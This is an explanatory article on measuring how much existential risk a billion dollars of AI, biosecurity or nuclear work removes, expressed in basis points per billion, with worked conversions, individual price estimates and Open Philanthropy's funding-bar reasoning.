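# How much existential risk a billion dollars removes: estimates for AI, biosecurity and nuclear work

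## What "basis points per billion dollars" means

An existential risk is the probability of human extinction, or of another disaster that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. Philanthropists and governments pay for work on several such risks, including those from advanced AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone dividing a budget between them needs to know how much spending another billion dollars on preventing each catastrophe would reduce its probability.

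Estimates of how much existential risk money can remove are usually given in basis points (bp), a finance term for hundredths of a percentage point. One basis point of existential risk is a probability of 1 in 10,000, so lowering the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.99% removes one. The unit spread after someone asked in 2021 how much readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good per dollar, would pay to remove a basis point. Such prices are easier to compare when converted to basis points removed per billion US dollars (bp per billion), because a larger number then means a better use of money.

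### Risk times share removed

The unit rests on one identity:

bp per billion = 10,000 × risk × share removed by the next billion

The risk is the probability of catastrophe from one source over a stated span of time. The share removed, also called tractability, is the fraction of that probability that the next billion dollars removes. Multiplying by 10,000 converts the result to basis points. If a billion dollars removes 1% of a 10% risk, the result is 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.01, or 10 bp per billion. If it removes 1% of a 0.1% risk, the result is 0.1 bp per billion, a hundred times less, even though the work reduces its own risk by the same proportion.

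The share is an expected value, so a billion dollars that has a 1-in-50 chance of halving a risk, and otherwise has no effect, counts as removing 1% of it. The share can also be negative if the spending increases the risk.

Phrases like "a 20% cut in risk" often cause errors because they are ambiguous. The philosopher David Thorstad explains in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that such a phrase can mean a relative reduction, such as a fall from 10% to 8%, or an absolute one, such as a fall from 30% to 10%. Basis points always measure the absolute reduction, while the share of risk removed is a relative measure.

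The identity gives the fall in one risk. Total existential risk falls by slightly less, because a world that avoids one catastrophe may still suffer another. Over a single century the difference is small. If the combined risk from everything other than AI is 7% and independent of AI risk, a 10 bp cut in AI risk lowers total risk by 9.3 bp.

### Ord's reference values

The 10% and 0.1% in the example match two estimates by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord gave a personal best guess for each of the main risks over the following 100 years, and many later calculations start from those numbers.

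| Source of risk | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe in 100 years | Basis points at stake | bp per billion if the next billion removes 1% | Share the next billion must remove to reach 1 bp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | about 333 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |

With these values, a billion dollars spent on nuclear work could score at most 10 bp, even if it eliminated all existential risk from nuclear war. A billion dollars spent on AI work would score the same by removing 1% of the existential risk from AI.

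In *The Precipice Revisited*, from February 2024, Ord said that the estimates were round numbers and that "none of them have moved that far", so he described the direction of change instead of giving new figures. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to lapse in 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had pulled out. Ord's original figure was low because no known scientific pathway led from an all-out war with current arsenals to extinction, and larger arsenals would weaken that reason. The picture for pandemics was mixed. Companies had produced Covid vaccines within a year, but governments spent little on defence against the next outbreak, and language models could help a would-be attacker. The picture for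 AI was also mixed, because governance had improved but the largest technology companies were racing each other.

Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower, which gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject and suggested that errors of 10 to 50 times were possible for some risks. Aird also noted that Ord doesn't specify whether "unaligned AI" covers only systems that pursue their own goals or also obedient systems controlled by a malicious owner. This matters for the identity because a billion dollars spent on keeping AI away from malicious owners removes none of Ord's 10% under the narrower definition.

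### Other ways of quoting the same price

Estimators rarely use bp per billion. Many quote dollars per basis point, which is $1 billion divided by the bp per billion. Others quote dollars per "world saved", the cost of removing 100% of risk at the same rate, which is 10,000 times the cost of a basis point. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of such prices, Nuño Sempere (2026) converts a figure of $200 trillion per world saved from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to $20 billion per basis point, or 0.05 bp per billion. The Effective Altruism Forum post *microdooms averted by working on ai safety* measures risk in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so a basis point is 100 microdooms.

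The figure can also be expressed as a cost per life saved. With 8 billion people alive, a 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing everyone's death saves 800,000 lives in expectation, so 1 bp per billion dollars equals $1,250 per life, counting only people alive today. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) used the same arithmetic to explain why mathematicians might work on AI safety. He wrote that cutting the risk by 0.1%, or 10 bp, would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

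| bp per billion | Dollars per basis point | Dollars per world saved | Dollars per microdoom | Dollars per present life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $20 billion | $200 trillion | $200 million | $25,000 |
| 0.25 | $4 billion | $40 trillion | $40 million | $5,000 |
| 1 | $1 billion | $10 trillion | $10 million | $1,250 |
| 10 | $100 million | $1 trillion | $1 million | $125 |
| 100 | $10 million | $100 billion | $100,000 | $12.50 |

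The row at 0.25 bp per billion matches the estimate by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that about $5,000 spent on bed nets saves a life from malaria. A donor who counts only people alive today, and who trusts both numbers equally, should therefore prefer existential risk work to bed nets if it removes more than 0.25 bp per billion, and bed nets if it removes less. Trusting both numbers equally is hard, because GiveWell's figure draws on field trials, which can't be run for extinction.

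### Worth, willingness to pay and cost

"A billion dollars per basis point" can describe the value of removing a basis point of risk, the most a funder should pay to remove one, or the actual cost of removing one. These amounts often differ by orders of magnitude.

The worth of removing one basis point of risk depends on the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Avoiding one basis point is worth a hundredth of that, or $1,000 a head, which comes to about $340 billion for the population of the United States. It comes to $8 trillion for all 8 billion people at the American valuation. In most of the scenarios Jones models,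 a country can justify spending at least 1% of GDP every year on AI risk without placing any value on future generations. Counting future generations gives far larger sums.

No philanthropist has $8 trillion, so the most a funder should pay for a basis point can be far less than the basis point is worth. Suppose a funder has $1 billion and three candidate projects, each of which needs $500 million: a research institute that would remove 20 bp, a treaty campaign that would remove 5 bp and a stockpile of protective equipment that would remove 1 bp. The budget covers the institute and the campaign. The campaign is the worse buy of the two, at $100 million per basis point, so $100 million is the most this funder should pay for a basis point anywhere. The funder should turn down the stockpile, which costs $500 million per basis point, even though that price is far below both the worth of $8 trillion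 and the $4 billion that the bed-net comparison implies. A budget of $1.5 billion would also cover the stockpile and raise the limit to $500 million, although the projects and the worth of a basis point would be the same.

Cost is the amount a particular project spends to reduce existential risk by one basis point, here $25 million for the institute. Only cost measures the effect of money on risk.

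Sempere illustrates the gap with headphones. Good ones brought him between $6,000 and $100,000 of value in productivity and mental health, and he would have paid $6,000 had there been no alternative. But excellent headphones sell for less than $500, so paying $6,000 would have been a mistake. Sempere suspects that confusion on this point has inflated the valuations of projects aimed at the long-term future. This is plausible, because almost any project can look superb when its cost is compared with the value of a saved world.

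### The next billion and the average billion

The identity refers to the next billion dollars because earlier money has usually bought the cheapest reductions in risk. Economists call the effect of the next dollar marginal, as opposed to the average effect of all dollars spent so far.

A simple model with logarithmic returns illustrates the difference. In this model, every doubling of total spending removes 10% of the remaining risk, and the world has already spent $10 billion. Another billion raises the total by a factor of 1.1, which is 0.1375 of a doubling, because 2 to the power 0.1375 is about 1.1. It therefore removes 1 − 0.9^0.1375, or about 1.4%, of the remaining risk. If that risk is 10%, the reduction is about 14 bp per billion.

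If the world had spent only $1 billion so far, the next billion would double the total and remove 10% of the risk. After $100 billion, the next billion would remove only 0.15%. Once spending is large, the share of risk removed by each extra billion is roughly inversely proportional to the total already spent, so an estimate made when a field was small no longer applies after its budget has grown tenfold.

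The average effect of past spending misleads in the other direction. In this model, the risk was 14.2% when total spending was $1 billion and is now 10%. The $9 billion spent in between removed about 420 bp, an average of 47 bp per billion. A funder who used that average to predict the effect of the next grant would overstate it more than threefold.

The microdoom post makes the same contrast with people in place of dollars. If the 350 or so people in AI safety together lower existential risk by 10 percentage points, each averts 286 microdooms on average. If instead returns are logarithmic, and an ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 points, one more recruit averts 49. If returns are linear, and growing from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 points, one more recruit averts 10. All the inputs are assumptions, and the post is labelled "extremely naive and simple".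 Still, the last two estimates differ by a factor of five because they rest on different guesses about how risk falls as the field grows. No experiment can settle which guess is right, since nobody can run several copies of the world with different budgets.

### Time spans and kinds of catastrophe

The software engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, recounts that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Ord's figure for AI is also 10%, but Hubinger's claim is much stronger because it covers ten years rather than a hundred and counts only extinction. Anyone who accepts it must also put Ord's broader quantity above 10%, while Ord's estimate doesn't imply so high a risk in the next decade. Gold objects to any such number,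 arguing that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, is similarly sardonic about making up numbers. If they are right, the first factor in the identity is less certain than its decimal form suggests, but a funder who declines to estimate it still has to decide how to divide the budget.

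If each period carries the same risk r, the risk over N periods is 1 − (1 − r)^N, a formula Thorstad sets out. A risk of 10% per century is then about 1.05% per decade. A programme that removes 1% of that risk for the whole century yields 10 bp, but it yields only about 1 bp if its effect fades after ten years. An estimate in bp per billion therefore depends on how long the benefit is assumed to last, and many estimators don't state that assumption.

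Spreading the century's risk evenly across its decades is a fair first approximation for nuclear war but a poor one for AI. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Robert Wiblin's 2026 interview, Ord gave 2038 as a median date for AI capable of taking over the world, with an 80% interval from roughly three years to more than 100 years away. On this view, a large part of the century's AI risk falls within its first few decades, so dividing the century figure by ten would badly understate the risk in the coming decade.

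Very long spans distort in a different way, by making an enormous reduction in risk sound trivial. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 0.0001 bp, would be worth at least a hundred million lives if humanity could last a billion years. Thorstad replies that this reduction applies to the risk over the whole billion years. Even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires a risk below about two in a million in every century, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 1 in 6 that Ord gives for total existential risk this century. Most of that reduction lies in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

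It also matters which outcomes count as existential catastrophes. Ord counts extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2023), in *My views on "doom"*, separates dying from having a bad future and sees a good chance of bad futures without extinction. Popular usage is looser. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), found people using "doom" for extinction, for the collapse of civilisation and for humanity's loss of control over society. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition either. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, examines whether to define such a catastrophe as a loss of expected value or a loss of potential.

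A broader definition of existential risk raises the total risk, so removing a given share of it yields more bp per billion. It also makes the conversion into lives less reliable, because the figure of $1,250 per present life holds only if the catastrophe kills everyone. Suppose half of a 10% existential risk consists of futures in which people live on under a permanent tyranny. A billion dollars that removes 1 bp, split evenly between the two halves, then saves 400,000 present lives in expectation, at $2,500 each. That price leaves out any benefit from reducing the risk of tyranny.

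## What individuals answered when asked for a price

In November 2021 Linchuan Zhang, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how many dollars they would trade off against a 0.01% chance (one basis point) of existential catastrophe. The question spread the use of basis points. Zhang asked readers to imagine a sympathetic funder with plenty of cash, such as Open Philanthropy, and to count catastrophes over the next 100 years, as Ord does.

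Zhang wanted a price so that research organisations could rule out weak causes quickly. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids this century at about 1 in 1,000,000, or 0.01 basis points. If removing one basis point of risk is worth $100 million, eliminating the asteroid risk is worth $1 million, and an asteroid project that costs much more isn't worth studying on those grounds.

Zhang changed the definition of existential risk during the discussion. He first used the standard one, which covers catastrophes that either wipe out intelligent life originating from Earth or "permanently and drastically" curtail its potential. Because "drastically" was vague, he replaced it with a threshold: a catastrophe counts if it permanently holds the value of the future below 50% of what it could otherwise have been. A catastrophe that permanently limits the future to 45% of its potential value therefore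 counts, as extinction does. One commenter thought the future might well fall short of half its potential even without a catastrophe, which would make it unclear what a catastrophe changes. The commenter suggested pricing something simpler, a 0.01% chance that an unnoticed asteroid kills everyone. Some respondents did in effect price extinction alone, so the answers don't all concern the same event.

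### Gut feelings and budgets

Zhang's own answer, which he called "very fragile", was a scale of prices with a different response to each.

| Cost per basis point | bp per billion | What Zhang would do |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10 | Fund it, if the estimate is resilient |
| $300 million | 3.3 | Lean towards funding if the grant can't wait, otherwise look for more research first |
| $1 billion | 1 | Lean weakly against funding it now, but pay for research and seed grants |
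| Far above $10 billion | Far below 0.1 | Reject it, and lean weakly against studying it in depth |

When a reader asked where the numbers came from, Zhang said he knew of at least one project that people had gone from rejecting to supporting within a few years, without learning anything important about it. He worked backwards from that change of mind to a price. He then raised the price once because he might be too optimistic about the project, and again because he expected more money to reach the field. He declined to identify his source, so nobody else can check the project's cost or its supposed effect.

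The second adjustment shows that Zhang was estimating willingness to pay, which rises with a funder's budget. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was giving heavily to this kind of work, collapsed a year after Zhang answered. That left the field with less money, so by the same reasoning its funders should insist on a lower price.

A friend of Zhang's reached similar, slightly smaller numbers by dividing all the money available to effective altruists by the remaining existential risk, then adjusting for the lower value of marginal spending. Dividing the $50 billion that another respondent assumed by Ord's overall risk of 1 in 6 gives $30 million per basis point before the adjustment. At that price, the budget would be just enough to eliminate the whole risk, but the method would give the same price even if money had no effect on risk.

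Oliver Habryka, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on existential risk, gave a "very rough gut estimate" of $1 billion per basis point of existential risk removed. He thought the field was already funding much more cost-effective projects but saw little hope of expanding them drastically without losing that cost-effectiveness.

Simon Skade broke the question into smaller guesses. He imagined that effective altruists had $50 billion and estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years if they lost some of it. The last column below converts his estimates.

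| Money lost | Skade's risk over 100 years | Basis points added per billion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – |
| $2 billion | 10.13% | 6.5 |
| $5 billion | 10.35% | 7 |
| $10 billion | 10.8% | 8 |
| $20 billion | 12% | 10 |
| $50 billion | 17% | 14 |

The first row with a loss gives Skade's price of $154 million per basis point. His method usefully separates the marginal billion from the average one and makes explicit his view that returns diminish, with the first $30 billion removing about 17 basis points per billion and the last $2 billion only 6.5. But each risk in the table is a guess, and the price depends on a difference of 0.13 percentage points between two of them. If Skade had written 10.2% instead of 10.13%, his price would have fallen by a third.

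Another respondent halved their estimates after reversing the question. Asked what sum could comfortably buy a basis point, this person first said $50 million of well-directed money, or $100 million of typical spending on the long-term future. The respondent then considered whether it would be acceptable to take $100 million away from that typical spending in return for one basis point, answered "absolutely not", and lowered the figures to $25 million and $50 million. These equal 40 and 20 bp per billion, the most optimistic of the substantial answers. The respondent suspected that others had overstated their prices by asking themselves only the first version of the question.

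### Prices that start from the value of a life

William Kiely derived his price from an estimate by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. Todd had written that he expected the Long-Term Future Fund to be perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a fund for global health. Kiely took $4,250 as the cost of saving a child's life through global health. At that rate, saving the 800,000 expected lives in a basis point of risk would cost $3.4 billion. Dividing by 10 and by 100 gives $340 million and $34 million per basis point, or about 3 to 29 basis points per billion dollars.

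Kiely introduced this as a "wrong method" because it starts from the conclusion. He also pointed out that the calculation attributes all of Todd's multiple to people who would die in the extinction, whereas Todd may have been counting future generations too. If future people made up 90% of the value Todd had in mind, the same multiple would imply a price ten times as high, $340 million to $3.4 billion.

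Kirsten Horton used the price of a life without any multiple. With 7 billion people alive and $5,000 as the cost of saving one, 700,000 expected lives are worth $3.5 billion. This is the bed-net comparison again, at 0.29 bp per billion instead of 0.25 because of the smaller population. Sempere, whose review of thresholds appeared years later, added future years with a discount:

worth of one basis point = 0.0001 × N × X / d

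Here N is a constant population, X is the dollar value placed on each person and d is the yearly discount rate. With 7 billion people, $5,000 each and a rate of 5%, the formula gives $70 billion. This is 20 times Horton's answer because dividing by 5% is the same as multiplying by 20. The formula counts the whole population again each year, so it values one year of a person's life at $5,000, which is roughly what GiveWell says it costs to save a whole life. The discount rate matters even more. For 10 billion people at $10,000 each, a rate of 3% gives $333 billion and a rate of 0.01% gives $100 trillion.

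Sempere soon described these results as upper bounds, because there are probably cheaper ways to remove a basis point of existential risk. In the review, he classes both his answer and Horton's as comparisons with spending that helps people today, so they measure what removing a basis point is worth rather than what someone would be willing to pay for it.

### Six bars and their median

Vasco Grilo turned several of these answers into a funding bar in *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund* (2022), to judge whether a climate fund was a good way to reduce existential risk. He used four of the forum answers, a figure that an anonymous person had sent him, and one from Open Philanthropy. He left out Horton and Sempere because he thought their answers were meant to understate their real bars.

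| Respondent | Dollars per basis point | bp per billion | Grilo's single figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $20 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Anonymous | $100 million to $10 billion | 0.1 to 10 | 1 |
| Habryka | $1 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion | 1 to 10 | 3.33 |
| Skade | $154 million | 6.5 | 6 |
| Kiely | $34 million to $340 million | 3 to 29 | 10 |
| Respondent who reversed the question | $25 million to $50 million | 20 to 40 | Not included |
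| Horton | $3.5 billion | 0.29 | Not included |
| Sempere | $70 billion | 0.014 | Not included |

Grilo's six figures range from 0.05 to 10 basis points of existential risk removed per billion dollars, a factor of 200, with a median of 2.17. The lowest is from Open Philanthropy, the only institution included, which meant it as a conservative lower bound. The other five range from 1 to 10, with a median of 3.33.

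That tenfold spread is narrower than the respondents' own uncertainty. The anonymous person gave a range whose upper end was 100 times its lower end, which Grilo reduced to its geometric mean. Using the five individuals' full ranges instead of single figures widens the spread to 0.1 to 29 bp per billion, a factor of nearly 300. There are so few individual answers that including the respondent who reversed the question, even at the lower of that person's two figures, would raise their median by about 40%, from 3.33 to about 4.7.

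David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, objected in a reply to Grilo that the individuals had given their bar for grants at the time, while Open Philanthropy had estimated the value of its last dollar. Denkenberger considered the last dollar the better standard. Grilo replied that money moves fairly freely between such funders, so their last dollars should be about equally effective, and that Open Philanthropy's number was lower mainly because it was an underestimate. Whether the climate fund looks worthwhile depends on which figure is used, because Grilo's model gave the fund 0.64 bp per billion, less than a third of the median bar but almost 13 times Open Philanthropy's figure.

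Later guesses widen the range further. A commenter on *Thresholds #1: What does good look like for longtermism?* (2023) thought that work to slow down AI could easily remove a basis point of risk for $1 million. At that rate, a billion dollars would remove 1,000 basis points, which is all of Ord's 10% risk from AI. The commenter believed that the whole future might depend on the next few years, which implies a larger risk than Ord's. Even so, such a price could apply only to the first small grants.

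The rough agreement between the 2021 answers is weak evidence that any of them is right. The respondents were volunteers from one forum, and at least one had Zhang's figure in mind while answering. Several of the numbers are also connected to the Long-Term Future Fund. Habryka made grants there, Kiely priced its grants, and Zhang mentioned another of its grantmakers who had informally given him similar figures. None of the answers names a project, the risk it would reduce and how it would do so.

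### How the numbers spread

Within months, Zhang proposed a fund with his price range as its target. In *.01% Fund* (2022), he suggested seed grants of $30,000 to $10 million for projects that might, if all went well, remove at least one basis point at a cost of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. When a reader asked for his estimates for some existing projects, Zhang answered that he had no effectiveness model for any of them. He explained that most work so far had gone into building the field and setting priorities, and that nobody understood the situation in AI well enough to say confidently whether the work was raising or lowering the risk. He therefore meant the fund mainly for projects outside AI, such as vaccine platforms and refuges.

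The discussion of the proposal includes a calculation of the right form, in which a project that removes 5% of a 3% risk lowers that risk by 15 basis points. But the 5%, which is the number a funder most needs to know, is an assumption.

In September 2022 Zhang added a warning to both posts. He called the estimates "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust" and worried that a secondary literature built on them would cause information cascades, in which people adopt a figure because others have, and its popularity then looks like independent support. He also wrote that he now saw more reasons to think the true price was above his range than below it. He still didn't think it crazy for people with little time to rely on his numbers, partly because others had reached similar ones independently.

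A month earlier, Eli Lifland (2022) had already reused Zhang's range in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, which tests whether existential risk work beats other charity for a donor who values only people alive today. Lifland divided Zhang's $100 million to $1 billion by 800,000 expected lives and used the result, $125 to $1,250 per life, as the cost-effectiveness of "general x-risk prevention". He compared this with $4,500 per life for global health and about $450 for the equivalent benefit from animal welfare work, and concluded that strongly preferring existential risk work probably required caring about future people.

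A commenter pointed out that Lifland had treated Zhang's proposed funding threshold as an estimate of what money could achieve. Zhang's proposal didn't show that anyone could reduce existential risk by a basis point for $100 million, just as proposing that GiveWell fund charities that save a life for $500 wouldn't show that such charities exist. Zhang replied that Lifland's approach wasn't clearly wrong, since a price that fits a limited budget might also describe real opportunities. He conceded that some of his favourite projects would help civilisation recover after most people had died, so they would save fewer present lives than the division assumes. He also said that much of his intuition "grew out of an afternoon of relatively clear thinking", followed by a few days of weaker thought and conversation.

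Lifland also estimated particular risks separately, and these estimates are equally sensitive to judgment. For AI, he borrowed an old 80,000 Hours guess that another $100 million a year would remove 1% of the risk, and assumed the spending would last 30 years. If the risk is 10%, as Ord estimates, $3 billion removes 10 bp, which is 3.3 bp per billion or $375 per life. For biological risk, he started from a published estimate that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk. This gives $104,000 per life, which Lifland cut to $1,000 because the source was conservative and the same work would also prevent smaller pandemics.

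His figure for nuclear war, $1,250 per life, supposedly assumes that nuclear risk is as tractable as biological risk. But the calculation uses $25 billion for a 1% reduction, which matches neither the published $250 billion nor the $2.4 billion that his adjusted biological figure implies. Using $250 billion would give $12,500 per life, which is less cost-effective than bed nets. Using $2.4 billion would give $120 per life, which is more cost-effective than anything else in his comparison.

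Todd replied that future donations would add to tens of billions of dollars, and that returns at that level are probably 10 to 100 times lower than on the first billion. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought AI risk much less tractable than the 80,000 Hours figure implied, given the projects available to fund. If the AI estimate fell by a factor of 12 or more, Lifland's hypothetical donor would do better to give to global health.

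Other work drew on the same few answers. Sempere reports that Thomas Kwa compiled an unpublished list of prices for many kinds of effective altruist work by calculating back from Zhang's figure, and Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities used such ranges in a later comparison of causes. One forum commenter defended the figure, saying that Zhang had spent only a few hours on it but was well informed. A reader who saw the number in several of these places could easily mistake it for the result of several investigations.

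### Grilo's objection to guessed reductions

Grilo later distrusted calculations that start from such numbers, including some he had once accepted. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (Grilo, 2024) illustrates the problem with his own median bar of 2.17 basis points per billion dollars, which is a risk reduction of 2.17 × 10^−13 per dollar. Multiplying that by an expected 1.4 × 10^52 future lives gives 3 × 10^39 lives saved per dollar.

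He thinks the multiplication is invalid because preventing extinction in one year shifts most of the probability to worlds where humanity dies out slightly later, and very little to worlds with astronomical numbers of people. He adds that, as far as he knows, people have always "directly guessed" both the reduction in risk and its effect on the value of the future.

The replies focused on the value of the future. Owen Cotton-Barratt imagined a new danger with a 1% chance of ending the universe at once. The danger would lower the expected value of the future by 1%, so removing it must restore that 1%. He also noted that birth takes up about 0.0001% of a life, yet medical care during birth can add decades. A commenter called Larks compared advanced AI to a bullet, since shielding someone for the millisecond in which it would strike can give them another 50 years. Grilo answered that a danger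 becomes harder to remove as more value depends on removing it. Cotton-Barratt called this "dogmatically sticking with the prior".

Another commenter, tobycrisford, pointed out that if preventing extinction in 2025 leaves the chance of a long future unchanged, it must raise the chance of extinction in later years for a humanity that has survived 2025. Grilo accepted this implication, but tobycrisford saw no reason to expect it, since a world that gets better at avoiding disasters in one year should be no worse at it in the next. This objection seems right, and it undermines Grilo's main argument. His complaint about guesswork still stands, because Cotton-Barratt, Larks and tobycrisford defended the value of avoiding extinction in their replies but did not measure how much extinction risk a dollar removes.

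Grilo's best guess is that humanity has a 1 in 10 million chance (0.001 bp) of dying out in the next ten years. If he is right, no sum of money could reduce extinction risk over that decade by 2.17 bp, the 2022 median.

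## How funders set a bar

A large funder has to treat similar applicants alike, so it needs a rule for turning proposals down. In principle it can reason like the funder with three candidate projects: rank the available grants by risk removed per dollar and pay for them from the top down until the money runs out. The last grant it can afford sets its funding bar, which any new proposal has to beat. An invented list shows how the bar depends on the budget:

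| Grant | Cost | bp removed | bp per billion | Total cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | 5 | 50 | $100 million |
| B | $200 million | 4 | 20 | $300 million |
| C | $300 million | 3 | 10 | $600 million |
| D | $400 million | 1 | 2.5 | $1 billion |

A funder with $300 million can afford A and B. Its bar is 20 bp per billion, so it should reject a new project that offers 15 bp per billion. A funder with $600 million can also afford C, which lowers its bar to 10, so it should accept the same project. If the richer funder kept the bar at 20, it would leave half its money unspent. With logarithmic returns, ten times the budget lowers the bar to about a tenth.

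### The value of the last dollar

Funders also choose when to spend. Open Philanthropy expected to give away most of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's fortune within their lifetimes. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, explained its reasoning in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. If returns diminish, the last dollar the foundation gives away will achieve the least. Spending a dollar today leaves one less to give at the end, so each year the foundation should fund every grant that would achieve more per dollar than its last dollar would, and keep the rest invested.

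A colleague of Cotra's was modelling how much to give to global health each year. In the model, invested money grows by a steady percentage, while good opportunities shrink by a steady percentage as other donors take them and the world gets richer. The best plan under these assumptions is to give a constant fraction of the money each year, which could be zero. Cotra didn't expect existential risk spending to follow such a smooth path. She thought the best opportunities in AI would come five to ten years before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Before that window, there are few people to fund and they know too little about the problem, and after it, other donors may already be funding the work.

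### A floor of $200 trillion per world saved

To apply the rule, a funder has to know what its last dollar will achieve. In global health, a natural candidate for that dollar is GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to extremely poor people. So many people have about the same very low income that Open Philanthropy could have given GiveDirectly its whole budget without each dollar doing much less good. Cotra looked for a "GiveDirectly of longtermism", a single project that could absorb the whole budget and reduce existential risk by roughly the same amount per dollar throughout. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future should be a main aim of giving.

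Cotra settled on research to speed up responses to new pathogens. AI safety was too small a field to absorb that much money, whereas biology is expensive and already employs many people. Developing a vaccine or antiviral and starting to distribute it took several months to a year, and she thought heavy spending could cut that to a month or a few weeks. The money would pay for rapid on-site detection, faster drug design and stockpiles of broad-spectrum vaccines, which target a mechanism common to a family of viruses.

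The estimate assumes that civilisation will develop this ability eventually. Spending brings the date forward, for example from 2041 to 2040, and removes some fraction of the existential risk from pandemics during the year gained. Dividing the cost by the risk removed gave roughly $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point (0.05 basis points per billion dollars).

Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 existential risk from engineered pandemics, spread evenly over a century, is about 3.3 basis points a year. At Cotra's rate, a $10 billion programme would remove 0.5 basis points, or 15% of one year's risk. Cotra didn't give the programme's exact cost or the fraction she used, so readers can't tell from the interview which input matters most.

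Open Philanthropy meant the figure to be conservative. It would probably have spread the money over several areas, and it already considered AI work more cost-effective. It was deciding how to divide its money between global health and existential risk, and it worried that it might run out of worthwhile existential risk projects to fund. A scalable project at 0.05 bp per billion dollars eased that worry. At that rate, saving the world would cost $200 trillion, which Cotra compared to everyone in the world working on the problem for 18 months. She thought that was a good price. The estimate didn't change Open Philanthropy's immediate plans, because the foundation was already struggling to find enough suitable grantees. Cotra had begun a second estimate, meant as a best guess, that focused on AI and divided the money among about ten projects.

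Readers of Zhang's 2021 question disagreed about what $20 billion per basis point meant. One took it as Open Philanthropy's bar and was baffled, because projects that narrowly missed funding seemed far more cost-effective. Another replied that Cotra had described a floor on cost-effectiveness. The first reader then asked how a floor was useful, since a funder who wants to approve grants needs an upper limit on how cost-effective its last dollar could be. The answer was that even the floor beat GiveWell's charities. That holds only for donors who care about future generations, because saving a present life at the floor costs five times as much as saving one with bed nets.

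Cotra's own account supports the second reader. The confusion is understandable because she presented the number as an estimate of the last dollar, which is supposed to set the bar. But her number is a floor, so it can justify rejecting a project but not approving one. If faster vaccines can absorb the whole budget at 0.05 bp per billion, funders should reject a project that offers 0.01 bp, but one that offers 0.1 bp might still be worse than the real last dollar. Sempere likewise reads the figure as a comparison with global health work, not as the price a funder should expect to pay.

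### The 2023 reset

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy immediately warned that it would have to raise its bar, because organisations that had relied on FTX's foundation would now turn to Open Philanthropy for money. Moskovitz's shares in Meta had also fallen, and more people were seeking grants. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism while it worked out a new bar.

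Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described the foundation's method in early 2023 in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky merged their lists and added some grants made by funders associated with FTX. One grant was supposed to rank above another if the foundation would choose it when it could make only one of the two. The rankings mixed rough estimates of impact with grantmakers' intuitions. Staff sometimes split a grant, so that its first million dollars could rank well above its second.

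Karnofsky then worked out how much the foundation could spend each year. At a real investment return of 5%, spending about 8% of the initial capital a year exhausts it in 20 years, and spending about 5.5% exhausts it in 50. He assumed that longtermist work would receive 30% to 50% of the foundation's money. He cut the ranked list into tiers and compared the cost of funding each tier and everything above it with the annual budget. The foundation decided, "with a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in tier 4 or better. It would fund tier 5 only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

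Measured by dollars, about 40% of its own longtermist grants from those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% tier 5. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a single estimate of the share that would still qualify, but he expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise. The bar rose mainly because there were more good proposals for the same money.

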